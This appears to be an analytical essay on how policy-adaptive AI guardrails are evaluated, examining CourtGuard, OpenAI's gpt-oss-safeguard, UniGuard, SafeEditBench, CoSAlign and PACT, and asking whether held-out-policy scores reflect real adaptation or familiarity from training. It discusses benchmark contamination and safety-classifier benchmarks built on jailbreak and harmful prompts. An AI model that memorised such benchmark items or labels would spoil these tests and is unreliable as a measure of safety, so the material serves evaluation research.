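CourtGuard leads the plain model by four edits out of 100. Each score is an average of three runs, which reduces random variation in the answers but not the sampling error from testing on only 100 edits. A score of 90% on 100 edits has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the lead could be due to chance.

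All three systems had the policy, so the comparison can't show what the policy added. The missing number is gpt-oss-20b's policy-blind score.

That score is probably high. Most people could recognise most vandalism without reading Wikipedia's rules, and simple programs could do much of it in 2010. *Wiki Vandalysis* describes a classifier that used obscenities, repeated text, misspellings and similar signs. It had an AUC of 0.887, meaning it would rank a random vandalism edit above a random regular one 88.7% of the time. The best entry in that year's competition on this corpus reached 0.922, according to PAN's *Wikipedia Vandalism Detection 2010* (2010). These classifiers were trained on labelled edits, so their scores aren't policy-blind scores for a general model, but they did learn the task without being given a policy.

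Common sense also helps a model match the labels. The labels are crowdworkers' judgments from 2010, while the policy text is from 2024, so any changes Wikipedia's editors made to the policy in between don't affect which answers count as correct.

Suleymanov and colleagues did switch off the policy search for some of their ordinary safety benchmarks. These are accuracies for CourtGuard on gpt-oss-20b, with two rounds of debate whenever it had a policy:

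| Benchmark | No policy | MLCommons policy | MLCommons and OpenAI policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailJudge | 81.7% | 84.0% | 88.7% |
| WildGuard | 86.3% | 86.7% | 87.6% |
| HarmBench | 78.1% | 80.0% | 85.2% |

The MLCommons policy added at most 2.3 points here. With a Llama model in place of gpt-oss-20b, it lowered accuracy on two of the three benchmarks. Adding OpenAI's policies helped more. Even the "no policy" prompts contained a long rubric on what makes a response dangerous, so the true contribution of written rules could be larger. Still, Suleymanov and colleagues measured the policy's contribution only where the rules were familiar, not on the task they present as new.

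### What the model may have known about Wikipedia

Wikipedia's rules are public, and so are years of editors' arguments over whether particular edits are vandalism. PAN's *Wikipedia Vandalism Detection 2011* (2011) quoted the site's definition of vandalism, whose main criterion is "a deliberate attempt to compromise the integrity of Wikipedia". The labelled edits have been available since 2010, so a model may have trained on test items and their labels.

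None of this proves that gpt-oss-20b learned Wikipedia's policies in training, but one verdict that Suleymanov and colleagues print suggests it may have. In that verdict, CourtGuard cites Wikipedia's policies on vandalism, reliable sources and neutral point of view, although the researchers describe loading only the vandalism policy. Either that policy mentions the other two or the model learned them in training.

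The paper's introduction describes a better test of adaptation than Wikipedia's policy, since most verdicts under Wikipedia's policy match those a guardrail would already give. In the introduction's example, a healthcare startup wants its chatbot to give general wellness explanations but refuse to diagnose anyone. A guardrail that has learned to block all medical advice would wrongly block the wellness explanations, so it would have to change its usual verdicts to follow this policy.

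A smaller experiment on European law comes closer to testing a reversal. Suleymanov and colleagues gave CourtGuard articles from the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and from a copyright directive, and told it to ignore ethics and apply only the law. CourtGuard often judged instructions for identity theft "compliant" with the GDPR because the chatbot that wrote them had not handled anyone's personal data. Nearly any safety policy would forbid such instructions, so the model went against a strong tendency, though the prompt explicitly told it to.

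A legal expert agreed with CourtGuard in 31 of 33 cases (93.9%). The expert reviewed CourtGuard's verdict and reasoning instead of judging each case blind, which probably raised agreement. Suleymanov and colleagues don't report how many of the 33 cases required the opposite verdict from the one ordinary safety norms would give. In their legal explanation, they also cite Recital 59 of the GDPR as saying that the law doesn't prohibit advice of this kind, but that recital is about how people can exercise their rights over their data.

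### Why labels flip under a single policy

Suleymanov and colleagues also rejudged their safety benchmarks under one standard, the MLCommons and OpenAI policies combined. They looked at items where CourtGuard disagreed with the benchmark's label, and changed the label only if three human auditors all agreed with CourtGuard.

They report that 14.67% of labels flipped in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat, which works out to 22 of 150 items and 39 of 270. Their error counts also give a minimum for all eight benchmarks combined. Before the audit, the one-round version of CourtGuard on gpt-oss-20b made 128 false alarms and 134 misses. Under the audited labels, the same verdicts included 89 false alarms and 77 misses. At least 96 of the 1,785 labels must therefore have changed, and the figures are consistent with 39 changes from "safe" to "unsafe" and 57 in the other direction.

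Their explanation is mostly that the benchmarks label different things:

| Benchmark | What the original label describes | Why one policy can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Toxic messages and attempts to trick the chatbot | If the chatbot refused or its reply is missing, the reply breaks no rule |
| BeaverTails | Whether a question and its answer are harmless together | Its categories are broader and include controversial politics |
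| HarmBench | Whether an attack produced one specific harmful behaviour | A reply can miss that target and still help someone do harm |
| WildGuard | Harmful request, harmful reply and refusal, as separate labels | A single verdict has to merge the three |

This matters for held-out policy tests because a model can score lower on one benchmark than on another even if the written rules are equally familiar. For example, one benchmark may label the user's request and the other the chatbot's reply.

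The flip rates are only a rough guide to decision disagreement. The audit skipped every item on which CourtGuard's verdict matched the old label, so it could have missed other differences. Some flips also correct plain mistakes. The old BeaverTails label for a gardening answer about foxglove was "unsafe", apparently because the answer mentions that the plant is toxic, and it is hard to think of a policy that would forbid mentioning this. Other flips are debatable. When a user asked how to find "chop shops", which take stolen cars apart, a chatbot suggested contacting the police and checking with junkyards. The auditors changed the label for this answer to "unsafe".

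The audit is also biased in CourtGuard's favour, because labels could only change to agree with it. The one-round version's accuracy rose from 85.3% to 90.7%, while that of WildGuard, an existing guardrail with the same name as one of the benchmarks, rose from 84.0% to 87.9%. A fairer audit would recheck a random sample of labels without showing the auditors any model's verdict.

### What OpenAI measured

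The evidence for gpt-oss-safeguard comes from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the internal test, a model reads several policies together and has to label each text under every one of them. It gets credit only if all its labels are right. The two public tests use ordinary F1. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Internal test, accuracy | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
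|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| Its base, gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Its base, gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal tool) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |

A score of 46.3% looks low because one wrong label makes the whole item count as wrong. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies each item involved. If there were five, and errors were independent, the 120B guardrail would be right about 86% of the time on each policy and its base model about 80%. With ten policies, the figures would be 93% and 89%. The guardrail's 13.8-point lead on the whole task could therefore reflect a lead of only three to six points per policy.

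OpenAI also doesn't report how often a text violated none of the policies. A model that always answered "no violation" would get all of those items right, so their share of the test items is the baseline for judging accuracy.

The table includes the base models before guardrail training, which many guardrail studies omit, and both guardrails beat their bases on all three tests. This is good evidence that the training improved labelling under the tested policies, but much weaker evidence about other policies, because the tested policies were OpenAI's own. For the 2022 moderation set, OpenAI used its internal safety policies, with one adapted to account for later changes. For ToxicChat, it used a short prompt adapted from internal policies.

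OpenAI doesn't say which policies it used in training. It does say that it trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool whose approach gpt-oss-safeguard copies, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments on policy labelling tasks. The experts were presumably applying OpenAI's policies. The 13.8-point gain may therefore have come from the guardrail getting better at reading policies in general, or from it learning how OpenAI's experts judge borderline cases. Only the first would lead us to expect a gain under an outside company's rules.

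gpt-5-thinking's score is some evidence for the first explanation. OpenAI's main reasoning models are trained directly on its safety policies, so gpt-5-thinking presumably was, yet the much smaller guardrails did slightly better. Training on a policy is evidently not enough for a model to label content accurately under it. But the guardrails may also have been trained on expert labels that gpt-5-thinking was not trained on. OpenAI notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat gpt-oss-safeguard when it reasons from the policy alone, so labels seem to contain information that the policy text doesn't.

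OpenAI does not present any of these as held-out policy tests. In its product announcement, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that reasoning helps the models "generalize over newly written policies", but the published evaluations don't test this.

Results from other researchers only partly fill the gap. Given the same prompt, the 20B guardrail got four more of the 100 Wikipedia edits right than its base model did. The larger version of the guardrail did badly on SafePyramid's fictional policies, but so did every other model tested.

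A comparison on ToxicChat shows how much a score can depend on matching the prompt to the test. With OpenAI's own prompt, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b reached an F1 of 79.9%, but Suleymanov and colleagues measured 32% for the same model with an MLCommons policy on a sample of 270 items. They had it judge the chatbot's replies, whereas many ToxicChat labels concern the user's message, so a good part of the gap reflects the mismatch in their table of causes. The model scored lower because the policy it followed disagreed with the labels, not because it had become worse at following policies.

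### Searching for a policy in the training data

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model had already read a policy. There are at least three ways to check.

One way to check whether a policy is new to a model is to search the model's training text. Infini-gram is a search engine that counts how often an exact phrase occurs in large open training corpora. It keeps a sorted index of every position in the text, so it can quickly look up a phrase of any length. OLMoTrace, from the research institute Ai2, finds long passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data of Ai2's OLMo models. A tester could search for Wikipedia's definition of vandalism with Infini-gram, or ask an OLMo model to explain the policy and trace its answer with OLMoTrace.

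OpenAI hasn't published gpt-oss's training data, so a match in another corpus shows only that the text was easy to collect. The lack of an exact match doesn't rule out exposure. A match in OLMoTrace doesn't prove that the matching document caused the answer.

The tester can also prompt the model with the title and the first half of a rule, and count how often it supplies the rest word for word. Blair-Stanek and colleagues used a related check when they had GPT-3 name the sections of the tax code. Policies are full of stock phrases that a model could complete without having seen the policy, so the tester needs a control, such as similar rules published after the model's release. If the model completes 40% of the policy's rules and 5% of the control rules, it has probably memorised many of the policy's rules.

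A failure to recite means much less, because a model can know a rule without being able to quote it, and some developers train their models not to reproduce long passages. This method doesn't require access to the training data, so it is the most practical of the three for closed models. However, it measures memory for wording, so it mostly tests surface novelty.

The third method is to use policies written after the model's training ended. Only this method can rule out exposure to the text. Wikipedia would suit it well because it keeps dated versions of its policy pages. A tester could pick clauses that editors changed after a model's release and collect edits whose verdict depends on the change.

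New policy documents often contain old rules. In March 2026, OpenAI released its safety policies for teenagers as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, five months after it had released the model. The published prompts can't have been in the model's training data. But ideas about what is suitable for teenagers are much older, and OpenAI could have based the prompts on internal rules that the model had already learned. OpenAI also wrote the prompts for this model, so their wording may suit the model unusually well.

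Dates can mislead in other ways. A developer's stated cutoff usually describes pretraining, and later fine-tuning may include newer text. Companies also update hosted models under the same name. And developers may train their next models on a test that was written after the current model's cutoff.

None of these checks replaces a run without the policy, which for the Wikipedia test would need only 100 edits and a shorter prompt.

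### Why a familiar test may still be useful

An operator might reasonably question whether a policy's novelty matters, since most real policies forbid threats, scams, harassment and other things that nearly everyone forbids. Even OpenAI's more unusual examples, a gaming forum's rule on cheating and a review site's rule on fake reviews, rely on ideas that models have encountered many times. If a guardrail will mostly enforce familiar norms, a test made of familiar norms resembles its actual use. A test with invented concepts, such as SafePyramid, could penalise a model for failing at something no customer will need.

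On this view, knowledge from pretraining is an advantage rather than cheating. A company hiring a Wikipedia moderator would be glad to find one who already knew the rules. Someone who only wants to detect vandalism can rely on the 90% figure, within its margin of error, wherever the knowledge came from. The premise also has some support, since the company policy that Sandoval and Topcu tested differed from ordinary safety labels on only 7% or 8% of items.

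Whether that is few enough depends on the alternatives. Suppose guardrail A is right on 92% of familiar verdicts but only 10% of changed ones, because it mostly ignores the policy. Guardrail B is right on 90% and 80%. If $c$ is the share of verdicts that the operator's policy changes, their overall accuracies are

$$A = 92(1-c) + 10c, \qquad B = 90(1-c) + 80c$$

A and B are equal when $c = 2/72$, or about 3%. Below that, A is better, and a familiar test ranks the two correctly. At 8%, B is better by about four points, but A would still score higher on a familiar test. The argument from realistic policies therefore needs an estimate of $c$ for real operators, and neither OpenAI nor Suleymanov and colleagues provide one.

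$c$ may also be higher among customers of policy-reading guardrails, because a company whose rules match the usual norms can install an ordinary safety classifier, which is faster and cheaper. Companies that write their own policy often do so because the usual verdicts are wrong for them, as with the healthcare startup that wants to allow wellness advice. Errors on items where the usual verdict is wrong may also matter more than the share of such items suggests, because the company wrote its policy to fix those verdicts.

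A familiar test isn't necessarily realistic, either. Kang and colleagues complain that many guardrail benchmarks use ad hoc categories with little basis in real policies and tend to overlook domain-specific risks. The mix of inputs can also be unrealistic. Half of the Wikipedia test is vandalism, compared with about 7% of the full collection. If a guardrail caught 90% of vandalism and wrongly flagged 10% of regular edits, then out of 1,000 edits in the full collection's proportions, it would flag about 66 that are vandalism and 93 that are not. Most of its alarms would be false even though every rule was familiar.

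## Bringing training policies closer to or further from the test

The most direct way to measure how much familiarity adds to a score is to change a guardrail's training policies while keeping the test fixed. If a model gains ten points from training on rules close to the tested ones and nothing from training on distant ones, much of a high score may reflect familiarity. Several studies have done part of this, mostly for other reasons.

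### Adding a benchmark's own policies

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small guardrail to recognise the same safety problem in different formats. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and rewrote them as prompts, conversations and records of AI agents at work. This training data contained no custom policies, but two of their tests, DynaBench and PolicyGuardBench, supply a policy with each item. In PolicyGuardBench, the guardrail must judge whether an agent's actions on a website broke a written rule. A third test, ATBench, consists of long records of agents using software tools.

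In a side experiment, Pham and colleagues added training examples made from PolicyGuardBench's own training set, including its policies. The table gives F1 scores for this change and for some of their other changes to model size, training data and training method. For the last four rows, they replaced the part of training that teaches the model to represent different versions of a case alike.

| Version of UniGuard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
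|---|---|---|---|
| Default, 0.6B parameters | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 |
| **With policies added** | 66.54 | 70.26 | 75.32 |
| 4B parameters | 67.05 | 65.80 | 74.74 |
| 8B parameters | 66.82 | 65.80 | 75.00 |
| No user prompts | 66.23 | 64.71 | 74.71 |
| No assistant responses | 66.01 | 64.54 | 74.84 |
| No conversations | 66.32 | 64.44 | 74.79 |
| No single-agent records | 62.35 | 60.45 | 73.80 |
| No multi-agent records | 63.13 | 63.23 | 73.78 |
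| Consistency regularisation | 66.37 | 64.43 | 74.31 |
| Triplet loss | 68.85 | 64.68 | 73.82 |
| Prototypical loss, by class | 49.02 | 46.03 | 53.79 |
| Prototypical loss, by case | 62.18 | 62.34 | 72.42 |

Adding the policies raised the PolicyGuardBench score by 5.5 points and the other two scores by 0.1 and 0.4. The next largest gain Pham and colleagues report on PolicyGuardBench is 2.0 points, from leaving out the part of training that keeps the model's confidence in line with its accuracy, so the 5.5-point gain is probably real. Pham and colleagues attribute it to the training and test policies belonging to the same safety domain.

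The gain is also larger than it looks, because a guardrail that flags everything has an F1 of about 60 on PolicyGuardBench, where about 42% of items are violations. UniGuard beat that baseline by 5 points without the added policies and by nearly 11 with them.

### What PolicyGuardBench keeps apart

The added policies were probably closer than "same domain" suggests. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025) built PolicyGuardBench from 733 recorded sessions in which an AI agent used a website. GPT-4o wrote two or three rules for each session, such as "Do not submit a form without filling mandatory fields", and 2,195 rules remained after cleaning. Wen and colleagues then paired the rules with other sessions on the same kind of site and kept about 60,000 pairs.

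Wen and colleagues split the data by session, with about four fifths for training and one fifth for testing. No session appears in both sets, but a rule can. There are about 27 pairs for every rule. Even if a rule had only five sessions and one of them fell in the test set, the chance that the other four did too would be about $0.2^4$, or less than 1%. So nearly every test rule probably also occurs in the training set, although they don't report the overlap.

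Other work on agent guardrails also splits its data by situation, so it holds out inputs rather than policies. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a dataset covering ten families of policies, with 698 scenarios for training and 254 separate ones for testing.

The UniGuard experiment therefore compares training on no custom policies with training on policies that are probably the same as the test policies. It doesn't test training on policies that are only similar. The added examples also gave the model practice with browser sessions and with this benchmark's labels, so the rules may not account for all of the 5.5-point gain. A fairer comparison would add the same number of sessions from the same websites, once with the benchmark's rules and once with unrelated ones.

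The tiny gain on DynaBench suggests that practice with one set of rules didn't teach the model to read policies in general. But there may have been little room to improve, since even GPT-5.2 scored only 76.9 there.

### Leaving out a whole website

Wen and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to holding out policies. Their sessions come from five kinds of site: a code repository (GitLab), a map, a forum (Reddit), a shop, and the shop's administration pages. They trained their guardrail on four of these and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each in turn. Average accuracy was 93.3% on the sites used in training and 90.8% on the site left out. They conclude that the guardrail learned patterns of compliance that carry over to other sites.

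The gap of 2.5 points compares different sites, so it mixes familiarity with difficulty. It is better to compare each site with itself. Wen and colleagues' error analysis of the main test, where training covered all five sites, makes a rough version possible:

| Site | Accuracy with the site in training | Accuracy with the site left out |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 94.0% | 90.2% |
| Forum | 90.7% | 90.2% |
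| Code repository | 91.1% | 91.2% |
| Shop | 89.8% | 91.7% |

(The error analysis gives no figure for the administration pages.)

Only the map shows a clear loss when the guardrail hasn't trained on it. The guardrail apparently did better on the shop without training on it, a sign that the two columns use different test items, so small differences mean little. Still, nothing here suggests that training on a site's own rules helped much once the guardrail had trained on the other four sites. The general model the guardrail was built on scored only 69% on the main test, so most of the improvement seems to have come from training on other sites.

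One explanation is that the guardrail learned to follow rules. Another is that the rules on the fifth site weren't very new. One model wrote the rules for all five sites from the same kind of material, and a rule about filling in mandatory fields makes as much sense on a forum as in a shop. Wen and colleagues don't measure how much the rules differ between sites, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

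A third possibility is that some of what carried over to unfamiliar sites was the labelling patterns of gpt-oss-120b, the language model that labelled most of the data by imitating human examples. When people relabelled 287 pairs, they agreed with the existing labels 89.8% of the time, and the guardrail matched the labels on unfamiliar sites about as often.

### One set of images under five policies

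Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, varied the training policy itself. Their benchmark, SafeEditBench, starts from unsafe images in an existing test set. Google's image editor, Nano Banana, changes only the harmful part of each image, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. The original and edited images are nearly identical, so a guardrail can't rely on the general look of a scene. All edits go from unsafe to safe because the editor refuses to make a safe picture harmful.

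Human annotators then labelled every image under five policies, which Google's Gemini had written. The policies run from L1, the most permissive, to L5, the strictest:

- L1 prohibits little beyond credible threats, targeted harassment, incitement and fraud. Every image in the benchmark is safe under it.
- L2 forbids hateful propaganda, gore, the glorification of self-harm and the exposure of private documents, but has no rule against sexual content.
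- L3 resembles an ordinary platform policy, with rules on nudity, violence, false medical claims and harassment.
- L4 protects social harmony and the state, and also forbids flaunting luxury cars.
- L5 is the policy of an imaginary theocracy. It forbids kissing, gambling, alcohol and images of public dissent, and makes 59% of the images unsafe.

Piao and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, under one policy at a time and tested each copy under all five. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers it writes itself. Their table shows the results for three of the five training policies. The columns give F1, except for L1, which gives accuracy because F1 is meaningless when no image is unsafe.

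| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained base) | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| L1, fine-tuning | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L1, reinforcement | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| L4, fine-tuning | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| L4, reinforcement | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| L5, fine-tuning | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| L5, reinforcement | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

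Within each column, the test is the same and only the training differs. In the L5 column, fine-tuning on L5 itself gave 84.4 and fine-tuning on L4 gave 58.4, a difference of 26 points. With reinforcement learning, the two scores were within a point of each other, with L4 training slightly ahead. How much familiarity adds therefore depends heavily on the training method.

Blocking every image, the usual baseline, gives an F1 of about 74 on L5 because 59% of the images are unsafe. Only the version fine-tuned on L5 scored higher.

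The version fine-tuned on L1 scores zero because every L1 image is safe, so the model learned to answer "safe" every time. A model that never flags anything has an F1 of zero under any policy, so these zeros are little evidence of the distance between policies. This model's accuracy under L5 would be 41%.

The benchmark is also small. Piao and colleagues mention 128 images in one place and 62 pairs in another, while their L1 accuracies are all consistent with a total of 118 images. At that size, a change of two or three points may come from two or three images.

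### Do losses follow shared categories?

If familiarity worked through shared categories, training on one policy should help most under the policies that overlap with it most. The next table compares the L4 and L5 versions with the untrained base. The list of shared subjects comes from reading the published policies.

| Trained on | Tested on | Main shared subjects | Change, fine-tuning | Change, reinforcement |
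|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | L3 | Sexual imagery, self-harm, harassment, false health claims | +3.7 | +1.3 |
| L4 | L2 | Gore, self-harm, private information | −6.0 | −1.4 |
| L4 | L5 | Sexual imagery, self-harm, challenges to the state | −11.9 | +3.3 |
| L5 | L4 | Sexual imagery, self-harm, challenges to the state | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| L5 | L3 | Sexual imagery, self-harm | +3.6 | +0.4 |
| L5 | L2 | Self-harm | −1.4 | −2.2 |

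Fine-tuning does produce a gain for L4 and L3, the pair with the most in common, but the gain from L5 to L3 is just as large with half as many shared subjects. The clearest counterexample is L4 and L5, where fine-tuning on L5 helped slightly under L4 but fine-tuning on L4 hurt badly under L5. Overlap and decision disagreement are the same in both directions, so neither alone can explain the difference.

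Strictness explains it better. Under L1 every image is safe, so accuracy there equals the share of images a model lets through. Fine-tuning on L4 raised this share from 47% to 63%, while fine-tuning on L5 lowered it to 41%. A more lenient model will do worse under a policy that blocks most images. But strictness doesn't explain everything, because the model fine-tuned on L4 also lost 6 points under L2, a lenient policy.

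Ordinary guardrail training may help little under unfamiliar policies. Piao and colleagues trained the same base by reinforcement learning on an older image-safety dataset, without any of the five policies. The trained model scored 45.6 overall on SafeEditBench, compared with 48.7 for the untrained base. Adding edited image pairs to the training data raised the score to 49.4.

### Chat models with three risk categories held out

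This problem also arose in earlier work on configurable chat models. A chatbot has to decide whether to answer a request, not just label it, and the operator puts the rules in its system prompt. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) calls these rules a "safety config". Its training method, CoSAlign, teaches a model to follow whichever config it receives.

Zhang and colleagues sorted risky prompts into eight categories, such as violence, privacy violations and "other harms". Each training config allows some of the categories and forbids the rest. Eight categories have $2^8 = 256$ possible subsets, and ten handwritten templates turn each subset into text, which makes 2,560 possible configs. They kept three categories out of training: weapons, drugs and sexual content.

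The test has five seen configs and three unseen ones, with 400 prompts each. The unseen configs allow drugs, allow sexual misconduct, or allow violence together with weapons. They are only partly new, because violence was a training category and many test prompts involve several risks at once. Zhang and colleagues' breakdown of the 1,200 prompts under unseen configs can be regrouped:

| Risks in the prompt | Prompts | Share |
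|---|---|---|
| Held-out categories only | 440 | 37% |
| Held-out and trained categories together | 511 | 43% |
| Trained categories only | 249 | 21% |

About 63% of the "unseen" prompts involve at least one category from training. The test configs also had a familiar structure, because Zhang and colleagues built them the same way as the training configs, by combining templates with lists of allowed categories. The new elements were mainly the category's name and definition, and the requirement to answer requests the model would normally refuse.

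Each response's score is $h \times f$, where $h$ is its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and $f$ is 1 if it obeys the config and −1 if it doesn't. A refusal scores zero, and a helpful answer to a forbidden request gets a negative score. The reported figures are averages of these scores. The untrained models had the config in their prompts but no worked examples, and the GPT models went through only the first of CoSAlign's two training stages.

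| Model | Seen configs | Unseen configs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| The same, with CoSAlign | 0.408 | 0.293 | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.264 | 0.212 | 0.052 |
| The same, with CoSAlign | 0.361 | 0.288 | 0.073 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.275 | 0.212 | 0.063 |
| The same, with CoSAlign | 0.376 | 0.289 | 0.087 |

The trained Llama scored 0.115 lower on unseen configs than on seen ones, but its untrained base scored 0.091 lower on the same prompts, so unfamiliar configs can account for only 0.024 of the drop. The remainders for the two GPT models are almost the same, at 0.021 and 0.024. The unseen tests are probably harder for any model, partly because 32% of their prompts mix allowed and forbidden content, compared with 17% in the seen tests.

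For Llama, training added 0.226 under seen configs and 0.202 under unseen ones, so about nine tenths of the benefit carried over to the new categories. The models learned to switch whole categories on and off, and could do so even for categories missing from training. This is a good result, but it doesn't show whether they could follow a rule that cuts across categories.

A second test in the same paper, CoSApien, is better suited to that question. Red-teaming specialists wrote five configs for realistic settings, with 40 prompts for each. A game studio's config allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. A publisher for Arab and Islamic regions forbids alcohol, and none of the eight training categories covers alcohol as an ordinary drink. The trained Llama scored 0.597, against 0.363 for a related Llama model that had five worked examples in its prompt. CoSApien has no matching set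 of familiar configs, so it can't measure how much the novelty lowered the score. The models are also old by now, so the test is useful mainly for its design.

### What PACT holds out

*Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with PACT, a chat model based on Qwen3-8B. PACT first checks a request against a global policy, which it learned in training and which operators can't override. If the request passes, PACT checks it against the operator's policy, which lists risk labels and assigns an action to each: comply, redirect the user to something constructive, or refuse.

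Si and colleagues' test set has 5,361 requests covering five risk labels that did not occur in training. For each request, they chose at random whether the policy told the model to comply or to redirect. This is close to a flip pair, but the opposite instructions apply to different requests.

All five labels in the test are new to PACT, but other parts of the test are familiar. PACT was trained to look up a label and take the assigned action on more than 500,000 examples based on risky prompts. An in-house model wrote the test requests and most of the risky training prompts, so the two may share a style. The test includes no labels from training to compare with the new ones.

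Si and colleagues also use CoSApien, but leave out the 21 prompts that mix allowed and forbidden content because automatic graders can't judge them reliably. That is a fair reason, but those prompts were among the most informative, since a model has to separate the two parts of the request instead of accepting or refusing all of it. Si and colleagues report that PACT followed operators' policies better than the models they compared it with. This ranking doesn't measure how much any of the models would have gained from training on the five labels.

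### Plotting the score against distance

These studies point to a better experiment: fix the test policy, vary only how far the training policies are from it, and plot the score. Augmented Policy Training varied its training policies too, but through random deletions and edits with no measured distance from the test. For an image guardrail, the experiment would take four steps:

1. Choose a test policy and a fixed set of test images, and work out the correct verdict for each image.
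2. Choose training policies that disagree with the test policy on, say, 0%, 10%, 20% and 40% of those images. They should all block about the same share of images, so that strictness doesn't distort the result as it did in SafeEditBench.
3. Train one copy of the same base model under each policy, using the same training images and the same number of examples.
4. Give every copy the test policy and score it. Test the untrained base as well, since nobody can vary what it learned in pretraining.

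Executable rules like those in PolicyShiftBench would make the first two steps cheap.

The plot needs careful reading, because the score can fall with distance even if the model's ability to adapt stays the same. Let $d$ be the disagreement between the training policy and the test policy, and $\lambda$ the model's accuracy on images where they disagree. If the model is right on 95% of the other images, the same weighted average as for guardrails A and B in the previous section gives these scores for three invented models:

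| Model | $d$ = 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the new policy ($\lambda$ = 95%) | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Follows it half the time ($\lambda$ = 50%) | 95 | 90.5 | 86 | 77 |
| Mostly applies the old policy ($\lambda$ = 5%) | 95 | 86 | 77 | 59 |

The second model's score falls by 18 points only because the number of contested images changes, since it handles a contested image equally well at every distance. The experiment should therefore also plot $\lambda$ by itself. A flat line would mean the guardrail adapts equally well to large and small changes in the rules. A falling line would mean it can handle amendments but not more distant policies, as PolicyShiftGuard's failure on the inverted privacy rule suggests.

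One test policy wouldn't be enough, because the result might depend on its subject. It would also help to separate training policies that are stricter than the test policy from those that are more lenient, because two policies can both be 20% away from the test policy while pushing the guardrail in opposite directions.

None of these studies included this experiment, though someone else may have run it. Piao and colleagues came closest, since their table fixes the test policy and changes the training policy. They also have labels for the same images under all five policies, so they could calculate the disagreement between every pair without new data. At present, only disagreements with L1 are easy to work out. Every image is safe under L1, so its disagreement with another policy is the share of images that the other policy blocks, which is 59% for L5.
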